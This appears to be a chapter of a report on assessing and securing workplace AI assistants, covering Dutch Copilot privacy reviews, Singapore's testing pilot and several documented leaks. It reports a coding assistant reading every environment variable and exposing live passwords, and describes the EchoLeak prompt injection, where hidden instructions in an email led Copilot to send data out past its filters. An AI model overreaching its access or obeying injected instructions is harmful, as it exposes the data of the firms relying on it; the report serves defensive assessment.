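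SURF still considered 18 months too long to keep diagnostic data, while Microsoft maintained that it might need the data for that long. The accuracy problem was harder to settle because Microsoft had added a "Workplace Harms" filter and explained its purpose in only four sentences. The filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on their messages, but without more detail, customers can't tell whether it also removes accurate information. Microsoft promised interface changes to encourage users to check answers, but some details remain confidential, so customers outside the negotiations can't judge whether the changes are adequate.

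SURF planned to reassess Copilot after six months. Microsoft reported the latest reassessment in May 2026. Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, wrote that the advice was unchanged and that both medium risks remained. Microsoft's headline was that deployment in the public sector "remains possible", which is accurate but more encouraging than SURF's earlier call for restraint.

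The Dutch assessors' main objections concerned the supplier's own records and false statements about people, and none of the four high risks involved a criminal. Executives in the World Economic Forum's survey worried most about data leaks and attackers. The difference arose partly because the assessors chose a DPIA, which is not a search for software flaws. Researchers later found such flaws in Copilot.

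The reviews did cover the danger that an assistant will find badly protected files, but customers had to fix that problem themselves. SLM Rijk told government bodies to put their access rights and data in order first, and expected this organisational work to take more effort than changing technical settings. IBD noted that Microsoft sells tools for labelling sensitive documents, but that labelling takes a lot of time and most municipalities haven't done it.

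SLM Rijk also began assessing Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped before finishing because the method did not suit a general-purpose tool. Copilot has no single purpose for an assessor to examine, unlike a system that ranks benefit claims, which can be checked for discrimination.

### Decisions by other public bodies

Amsterdam decided in early 2025 not to start a planned pilot of Copilot. The association of Dutch municipalities first reported that the city had stopped a pilot already under way, and wrote in its headline that "municipalities" were reconsidering the tool. PONT Data&Privacy found that the article concerned only Amsterdam and that no pilot had begun.

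IBD gave municipalities narrower advice than the DPIA. Where the DPIA's advice was not to use Copilot until Microsoft fixed a problem, IBD added the words "for processing personal data". It reasoned that some uses, such as drafting a notice to residents about an event, carry little or no risk. IBD advised against using Copilot at all for sensitive categories of data, such as medical or criminal records.

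New Zealand's Public Service Commission approved its *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* on 9 April 2026. The assessment builds on an earlier one of Microsoft 365 and covers only what Copilot changes. Lawyers and the privacy officer commented on drafts, and the risk ratings were then set in a workshop with the chief information officer and the project's senior owner.

This approach saves work as long as the earlier conclusions, such as those about loosely shared folders, still hold once an assistant can search everything. A weakness of the ratings workshop is that a project's owner usually wants the project to go ahead.

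Other governments wrote their own assessments. The Danish agency for public finance published a 245-page assessment of the same product, Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), and had to revise it within three months. Yacomine (2024) drafted one for the UK's data protection regulator, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, which runs to 169 pages, including guidance on how to complete the form. The updated Dutch assessment has 217 pages. These bodies work under different contracts and, in Britain's case, a separate version of the GDPR, but many of those pages must describe the same software.

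### Singapore's trial of outside testing

Outside specialists in Singapore tested how finished applications behave, whereas the Dutch assessors concentrated on what a supplier does with data. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation launched in February 2025 with its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The pilot matched 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore, and the others came from eight places including Britain, Germany and the United States.

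The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool that summarised medical reports, a bank's system for drafting emails to clients, and a service that checked messages for scams. Fifteen of the 17 summarised text, and 13 looked up documents before answering, as the example firm's assistant would. Only three used a model to direct an agent's steps. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person involved in the workflow.

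Sixteen applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so for most participants the outside test came after deployment.

Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Testers examined inaccuracy in 15 applications, harmful content in nine, compliance with the rules for a particular use in nine, security in three and inappropriate disclosure of data in three. Focusing on accuracy makes sense for a hospital, where a summary that gives the wrong number of polyps could harm a patient. But because so few tests covered security or disclosure, the pilot offers little evidence about leaks. In one of the few relevant tests, the firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property and its own hidden instructions.

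The pilot's most useful method came from Changi General Hospital, whose tool read medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. The test at first covered only the final output, but the tester, Softserve, then added two intermediate checks. It compared the facts the model extracted with a version approved by a medical expert, and used the decision tree in the medical guidelines to work out what those facts implied. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see whether the tool had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines.

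The most common problem, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating suitable test data. Historical records were scarce, and some needed new annotation by experts. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules restricted what testers could see. In four, the application recorded too little of its intermediate steps, and in three, testers struggled to repeat their results because the same input produced different answers.

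Even specialists can underestimate how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

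The organisers did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals. The report is good evidence of what outside testing involves, but it doesn't establish how many applications failed, what their owners repaired or whether the testing made any of them safer.

### The guidance that followed

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines published in January after consultation with more than 60 companies. An earlier draft covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leakage and hostile prompts. The final version added bias in decisions.

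The Starter Kit divides testing into three steps. The organisation picks the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each, tests the application, then decides from the results whether it is ready. It tests the output of the whole application first, then components such as filters, especially where the output falls short. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a chatbot for customer enquiries.

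IMDA recommends reusable public benchmarks for several risks, but none for data leakage, the risk executives name most often. What counts as a leak depends on the data an application can reach. Public tools can supply wording for the attacks, but a company has to create its own equivalent of the fake payroll file, which makes leakage one of the hardest risks to test with a ready-made kit.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, according to the OECD. One participant, Fourtitude, had a customer service chatbot tested for data disclosure, its handling of hostile prompts, and content about religion, race, politics and royalty. Its team concluded that companies can't "copy-paste" guardrails from one application to another, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*.

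AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants in the original pilot also wanted standards and accreditation for testers, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Without them, a company that pays for an outside test can't easily tell whether a good score reflects a secure application or a lenient tester. Testing firms would benefit commercially from accreditation, but buyers need some way to compare testers.

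### What an assessment costs

Many of the Singapore tests took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test had taken much of the time.

At an assumed rate of £100 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of testing would cost £5,000 to £10,000. The example firm of 5,000 people could easily afford that for an assistant that reads everyone's mail. Testing 20 AI tools this way would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one employee. These figures exclude legal review, contract negotiations and any DPIA because the pilot covered only technical testing.

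Hiring outside testers doesn't provide all the necessary skills. They know how to attack a chatbot, but only someone who works in payroll knows which details in an answer would be damaging. The pilot's organisers concluded that such experts were essential at every stage, and that companies underestimate how much of the experts' time testing takes. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained of the cost and complexity for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

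A 40-person accountancy practice could hire someone to intercept Copilot's network traffic, but it lacks the bargaining power to obtain a letter from one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, as the Dutch did. It can still benefit from the Dutch letter. Microsoft said that its changes would help all commercial customers, and it describes the 18-month limit as a general policy, so the practice gets the shorter retention period without asking for it.

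### Whether a small firm can rely on someone else's assessment

The accountancy practice could not repeat the Dutch assessment, but it could reuse parts of it, most easily the list of settings. IBD advised administrators to consider switching off Bing, the consumer versions of Copilot and Microsoft's public feedback forum, all of which let Microsoft process content for its own commercial purposes. Without Bing, Copilot relies on older information and answers less accurately, so the practice would have to decide whether the added privacy is worth it.

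Templates can also save time. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* is a form that health and care organisations can adapt, and it includes advice to consider separate assessments for different uses. Sahota (2025) announced Microsoft's own templates in *“Build Your Own” M365 Copilot DPIA templates for public sector and enterprise*. Suppliers are well placed to describe their products, but customers should be wary of letting them decide which risks the form covers.

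Other findings transfer poorly to the accountancy practice. The Dutch government's agreement with Microsoft limits what Microsoft may do with personal data, and the practice may have weaker terms. The 2025 update examined education licences, so the practice would need to check that its own licence works the same way. The assessment covers only privacy, so it doesn't help if the practice is mainly worried about leaking a client's secret takeover plan. The assessors also didn't examine the practice's own systems, so it would have to check for itself which of its folders are open to everyone.

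Summaries can also alter a review's findings. IBD states in its summary that Copilot can reach poorly restricted SharePoint documents even when the user lacks access to them. SLM Rijk says in its memo that Copilot relies on existing permissions, which matches Microsoft's description. A firm that read only the summary might look for a fault in Copilot and neglect to check its own permissions.

Shared assessments may favour already popular products, because a cooperative will examine the tool that most of its members want. Kimmijser wrote that Copilot was the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and contrasted it with uncontrolled tools that employees bring to work. A published assessment helps buyers, but a smaller rival without one could be safer.

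Even so, sharing assessments is the fairest way to establish facts about the supplier, such as what it collects and how long it keeps it. These facts take a lot of work to establish and are largely the same for customers with the same product and terms. Each organisation can then spend its limited time on its own folders, uses and settings, for which it remains legally responsible. For the accountancy practice, that might mean two or three days of work: reading the latest assessment in the original, comparing its own contract and licence with those assessed, restricting access to open folders and trying to extract a dummy file.

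SURF also asks institutions that start using Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about the filters. SURF could then notice a fault that recurs across many colleges and take it to Microsoft, even if each college saw only a couple of odd answers a year and might have dismissed them.

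## Security failures in AI tools that companies had approved

A company can assess an AI tool carefully, approve it and still lose data through it. An employee or an agent may expose data while doing permitted work. The tool may have a flaw that nobody had discovered at approval, or criminals may break into a supplier that holds the company's data or access keys. The tool may also change after the assessment, through an update, a new feature or a fault. All four have happened in documented cases, and in some of them an assessor could have foreseen much of the danger.

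### Permitted work that exposed data

In spring 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, weeks after their division had allowed them to use it. Samsung soon banned such tools. No evidence emerged that an outsider had read the code, but Samsung had no easy way to get it back from OpenAI's servers.

AI agents now make similar mistakes without anyone pasting anything. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported in September that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 companies in public repositories, online folders where programmers share code. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Taking the screenshots may have been part of the agents' job, since programmers often want a picture of a screen they have changed. The mistake was saving them where anyone could look, and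 nobody knows how many outsiders did.

An assessor could have foreseen this by asking where the agent could save files. Blocking uploads to public repositories would have stopped the leak. Even without that block, using invented customer data on the machines where agents test software would have protected real customers, though the unreleased features would still have leaked.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November case in which a coding assistant exposed data it did not need. During a routine code review, the assistant could not find its configuration file and instead read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings shared by programs in which developers often keep passwords. It read entire configuration files in ten separate sessions and exposed live passwords and access tokens for HR systems. Part of the evidence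 is the assistant's own account, which is weaker than a log because a language model can describe its actions convincingly but wrongly.

Telling the assistant not to do it again would achieve little, since such agents don't reliably remember earlier warnings. It is safer to run the assistant on a machine that holds no live passwords. A tester could have found the fault before launch with a dummy password, but only if they had thought to remove the configuration file first.

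### A flaw that customers could not have found

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack required no particular action by the victim, such as clicking a link. Copilot could pick up the attacker's email while gathering material for an answer, follow the instructions hidden in it and send internal data out of the company.

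Microsoft had built defences against such attacks into Copilot. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack evaded a filter for hidden instructions and a safeguard that removed links. Either defence might have passed a test with standard attacks, but researchers got past both by chaining several bypasses designed for Copilot, as a determined attacker would.

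Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, about four months after the report, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft says no criminals used the flaw to reach customer data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. That is plausible because the discoverers kept the flaw quiet until the fix was ready, but outsiders can't check the claim without Microsoft's records.

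An ordinary customer had almost no chance of finding EchoLeak before approving Copilot, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write and can send data out. An assessor can check for those three features without knowing of any flaw. Copilot had all three, so a cautious firm could have assumed that someone would eventually exploit them and kept its payroll and legal files out of Copilot's reach.

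### Stolen keys at connected suppliers

Testing Copilot more thoroughly might have revealed EchoLeak, but no amount of testing would have revealed the theft that affected users of Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers.

Drift held access tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Between March and June 2025, attackers got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm MWE. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace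 mailboxes, according to the security company Wiz. Some victims believe the attackers wanted contact details and support records for later attacks.

Google found that the thieves had not exploited any vulnerability in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025). They did not need to trick the chatbot either, so a prompt injection test would have been irrelevant. But an assessor could have checked how much data each token gave access to. A chatbot that collects sales enquiries has no obvious reason to read years of support cases. Narrower access would have reduced the theft, and accepting the tokens only from Salesloft's own network might have prevented it.

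A year later, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026. The second began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the attackers reached those machines the next day. Some customers' data therefore depended on the security of a company they had probably never heard of.

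Fireworks blames a group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a crime known as LLMjacking. The victim pays for the stolen use. In other cases, Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, so a stolen key can seriously harm a company even if no confidential data leaks.

Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced an incident to Fireworks, although David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks and stored driver's licence data there. On 7 October, an attacker entered it using Fireworks' valid credentials. Fireworks alerted Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connections. By 13 October, Uber had established that the attacker had accessed its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data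 Breach* (2026).

Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* gave the first count, at least 7,870 people in three US states. A week after Uber filed its notices, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) put the total at over 149,000. Uber said it had so far found no misuse of the data. An assessor could not have predicted the theft, but could have asked whether Fireworks needed so many real licence records.

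Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area containing records of coding-agent sessions. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, attackers obtained the key, copied the records and found that a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. They used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's office software, where they found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials.

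On 29 October, the attackers used one of the stolen credentials to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's users download extensions. Up to 5,000 users may have received one before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later. Cursor's *Security notice* that day listed one tampered version, and the fuller account in November listed two. A company could have assessed the genuine extension thoroughly and still installed the tampered one as an ordinary update.

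Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, exposed transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. It says that fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces may have been affected, and that the transcripts weren't labelled with the writer's name or company. The lack of labels offers less protection if someone typed a client's name into the chat. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that the exposed data also included keys to other companies' services.

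Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to retain data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Zero retention is still worth asking for, because a supplier that honours the promise has less data to steal. But Notion, a large customer with its own security team, evidently could not tell that Fireworks was breaking its promise, and a smaller buyer further down the supply chain has even less chance of noticing.

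Companies often tighten their checks on suppliers only after a breach. Notion announced an audit of its critical suppliers. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, after a breach there, and expanded its security reviews of other suppliers. Before signing a contract for an AI assistant, a firm can ask the vendor when it last reviewed its suppliers' security and what it found.

### A Copilot safeguard that stopped working

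Microsoft lets customers set a policy that stops Copilot from using emails labelled "Confidential". On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Inboxes were unaffected, but sent replies usually quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could presumably read some incoming mail too, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

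Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and confirmed on 18 February that the fix was in place worldwide. It said that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see, which is consistent with Copilot searching with the user's own permissions. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this statement misses the purpose of the labels. The objection is fair, since a company that labels an email to keep it out of an AI system has lost that protection even if the only reader is the person who wrote it. However, there is no known case of an outsider reading one of these emails.

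A company that tested the policy before the error appeared would have found that it worked. Microsoft's advisory gives 21 January as the date of the first complaints, but doesn't say when the code changed, so the error may be older. While the error was present, a test using only a dummy confidential message in an inbox would still have passed, but a tester who also saved a copy in Drafts could have caught it.

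Even specialists could miss the fault in their own systems. Office365ITPros, a website for people who manage Microsoft's office software, learned from a reader's comment that its account was affected. Microsoft had repaired the fault by the time the site ran a test. In that test, Copilot refused to disclose a confidential email about the fictitious "Project Bunny" but confirmed that the email existed. Such a confirmation could be enough to compromise a secret merger.

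### Reviews that are slower than releases

New models can also make an assessment out of date. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, published that month by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At that pace, Google would release about 30 models a year. Most assistants probably change models less often, but a yearly review could still describe a model that the assistant no longer uses.

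A firm would be no safer if it refused all updates. The fixes for EchoLeak and the confidential-email fault also changed tools that had already been approved, and Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted hidden instructions far better than a model released two months earlier. Firms need the updates, but they also need a way to detect when an update breaks a safeguard.

A firm's chance of catching a fault depends heavily on how often it tests. Suppose a fault lasts d days and starts at a random point between two tests, and that a test always detects the fault while it is present. If the firm tests every t days, its chance of catching the fault is d/t, or 100% if d is at least t. The Copilot fault lasted about 28 days, counting from the first complaints to Microsoft's confirmation of the repair, and the tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours.

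| Time between tests | Chance of catching the Copilot fault | Chance of catching the tampered extension |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 0.1% |
| One month | 92% | 1.5% |
| One week | 100% | 7% |
| One day | 100% | 46% |

The weekly test seems worthwhile for an assistant that reads confidential mail, because an administrator can automate a few questions about dummy files. It does not protect against a malicious update that disappears within hours. A firm could reduce that risk by delaying non-urgent extension updates for a day or two, but this would also delay ordinary fixes.

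AI features inside software that a company has already approved are easier to miss than a new model. Notion had stored the leaked transcripts for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. Fireworks sorted the chats into categories for this feature. A company that had approved Notion years earlier for sharing notes might never have considered that a second supplier would receive its employees' conversations with an assistant.

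The wording of a privacy promise can obscure the fact that a feature stores data. KIberblick notes that Notion's zero-retention promise to enterprise customers covers requests to the companies that run the models, but not chat history or Insights, which need stored data to work. Buyers should therefore ask about retention for each feature. Administrators can also turn off AI features that nobody has assessed, if the supplier allows it, and check for new ones after major updates.

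### What monitoring and notices can catch

Monitoring works best when misuse looks different from normal use. Uber's alerts did not go off, because the attacker used valid credentials in an environment that Uber had built for the supplier's access. The logs of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical purchasing agent looked normal for the same reason. An alert for unusually large downloads, or for a login from an unfamiliar network, is more likely to catch such misuse than one triggered only by failed logins.

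Cursor's monitoring detected unauthorised activity, and Cursor deactivated the key it had given Fireworks. That could not undo the theft of the records or, by itself, block the other credentials the attackers had found in them. On 1 November, Cursor detected and blocked the attackers' last attempt. Its monitoring probably shortened the attack, but thousands of users may still have received the tampered extension.

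A customer that can't watch its supplier's systems can check for leaks by planting bait in the data it sends. The security company Dragos tried this between July and November 2026, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials that would alert Dragos when anyone used them. Third parties opened some of the addresses and tried credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into suppliers' systems and that companies running models for online marketplaces had accessed prompts without authorisation.

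The result shows that prompts can reach strangers, but not how often, because the newsletter gives no rate. An ordinary firm could still use the method by putting fake credentials in a test account's chats and waiting for an alert that someone had tried them. An alert would be strong evidence of a leak, but the firm could conclude little from its absence, because a thief may copy a conversation without trying the password in it.

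If a contract requires the supplier to give notice of model changes, the customer can retest the tool after each notice. But suppliers can't warn customers about faults they haven't discovered, and nobody sends a notice before a malicious update. Breach notices also arrive late. Salesloft issued its first alert 12 days after the thefts from Salesforce accounts began, and Microsoft published its advisory 13 days after the first complaints about Copilot. Uber filed its notices with US states 34 days after the attacker opened its data.

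Early notices also tend to be incomplete. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel their old tokens, but its alert did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, then reported in November that attackers had reached some. On 2 November, it told Notion about access to a small set of data, which Notion believed to be artificial test records. Four days later, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved.

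Notion was right to cut its connections to Fireworks on 3 November, before it knew that. Replacing keys and suspending a connection causes a few hours of inconvenience if the first notice turns out to be accurate, whereas waiting for a full account can give an attacker several more days.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show how approved tools can fail, but not how often. Six published failures could come from a thousand approved AI tools or a million. The press rarely reports when an assessment rejects a dangerous tool or a permission setting blocks an attack, so the famous incidents are almost all cases where vetting failed or nobody did it.

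Most exposures go unreported. In the BlackFog survey that Coker reported, about 188 security leaders said they had experienced exposure through AI tools, far more than the number of well-documented public cases. Legal duties and incentives to publicise affect which cases become known. Uber had to notify state officials because the stolen records contained personal data, but a company that leaks a bid price may tell nobody. Security researchers have good reason to publicise a flaw even when no victim is known, as with EchoLeak, which Aim Labs presented as the first of its kind.

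Some reports of breaches are wrong. In June 2026, someone claimed to be selling a large set of Notion's data. Pyykonen (2026), writing for Notion in *Security update (July ‘26)*, said the company had investigated with outside help and found that the material was fabricated. Notion had an interest in denying a breach, but its denial is more credible because it admitted the Fireworks exposure a few months later.

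Incident databases can also obscure important differences between incidents. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that attributes privacy breaches to the Copilot fault. Microsoft said that users saw only what they were already entitled to see. If that is correct, the fault would not count as a breach under Verizon's definition, which requires confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party. Simply counting database entries would give this fault the same weight as the theft of 149,000 people's licence data.

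### Why strict permissions help against unknown flaws

A filter or a more resistant model lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while permissions limit how much data a successful attack can take, even if nobody knows about the flaw. If the firm of 5,000 people lets its assistant read only 200 mailboxes during the trial, a flaw that exposes every mailbox the assistant can reach would expose 200 instead of the 5,000 it would expose after a full launch. How much this reduces the harm depends on whose mailboxes they are, and the reduction would be much smaller if the first 200 included those of the chief executive and the head of HR.

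The Cursor incident is some evidence that the settings a company chooses when it approves a tool can protect it from a breach nobody foresaw. The stolen session records came only from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that kept prompts and code out of the data that Cursor could use for training and shared with Fireworks. A company that had required Privacy Mode for all its programmers would have lost none of those records. It could still have lost emails it had sent to Cursor's support team, and its programmers could still have installed the tampered extension.

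Companies also need to enforce the limits outside the tool where possible. Copilot's rule about confidential labels failed because of an error in Copilot itself, while users' file and mail permissions apparently still worked. A firm that wants to protect a merger folder should therefore deny the assistant access to it and use labels as a second layer of protection.

Even a narrow permission can give more access than it appears to. Cursor gave Fireworks a key to read one storage area, but the records there contained credentials that opened other systems. A company should scan data for passwords before letting a supplier or an AI tool read it, and delete old records that the supplier no longer needs. Cursor has since extended its scanning for secrets and restricted where suppliers' credentials will work.

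Restrictive permissions make an assistant less useful, because it can't answer questions about contracts if it can't read the contracts folder. If the limits make it useless, staff may go back to personal chatbot accounts, so the firm should widen access when a team shows that it needs it. Permissions also don't protect text that employees type into a chat. Notion's customers could have restricted every document and still lost a password that someone had pasted into the conversation, so staff need a safer way to share passwords.

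David recommends practising how to cut off a supplier quickly. The example firm could do this during the six-month trial by disabling the assistant's tokens, timing how long that takes and checking whether the assistant can still access any connected service.
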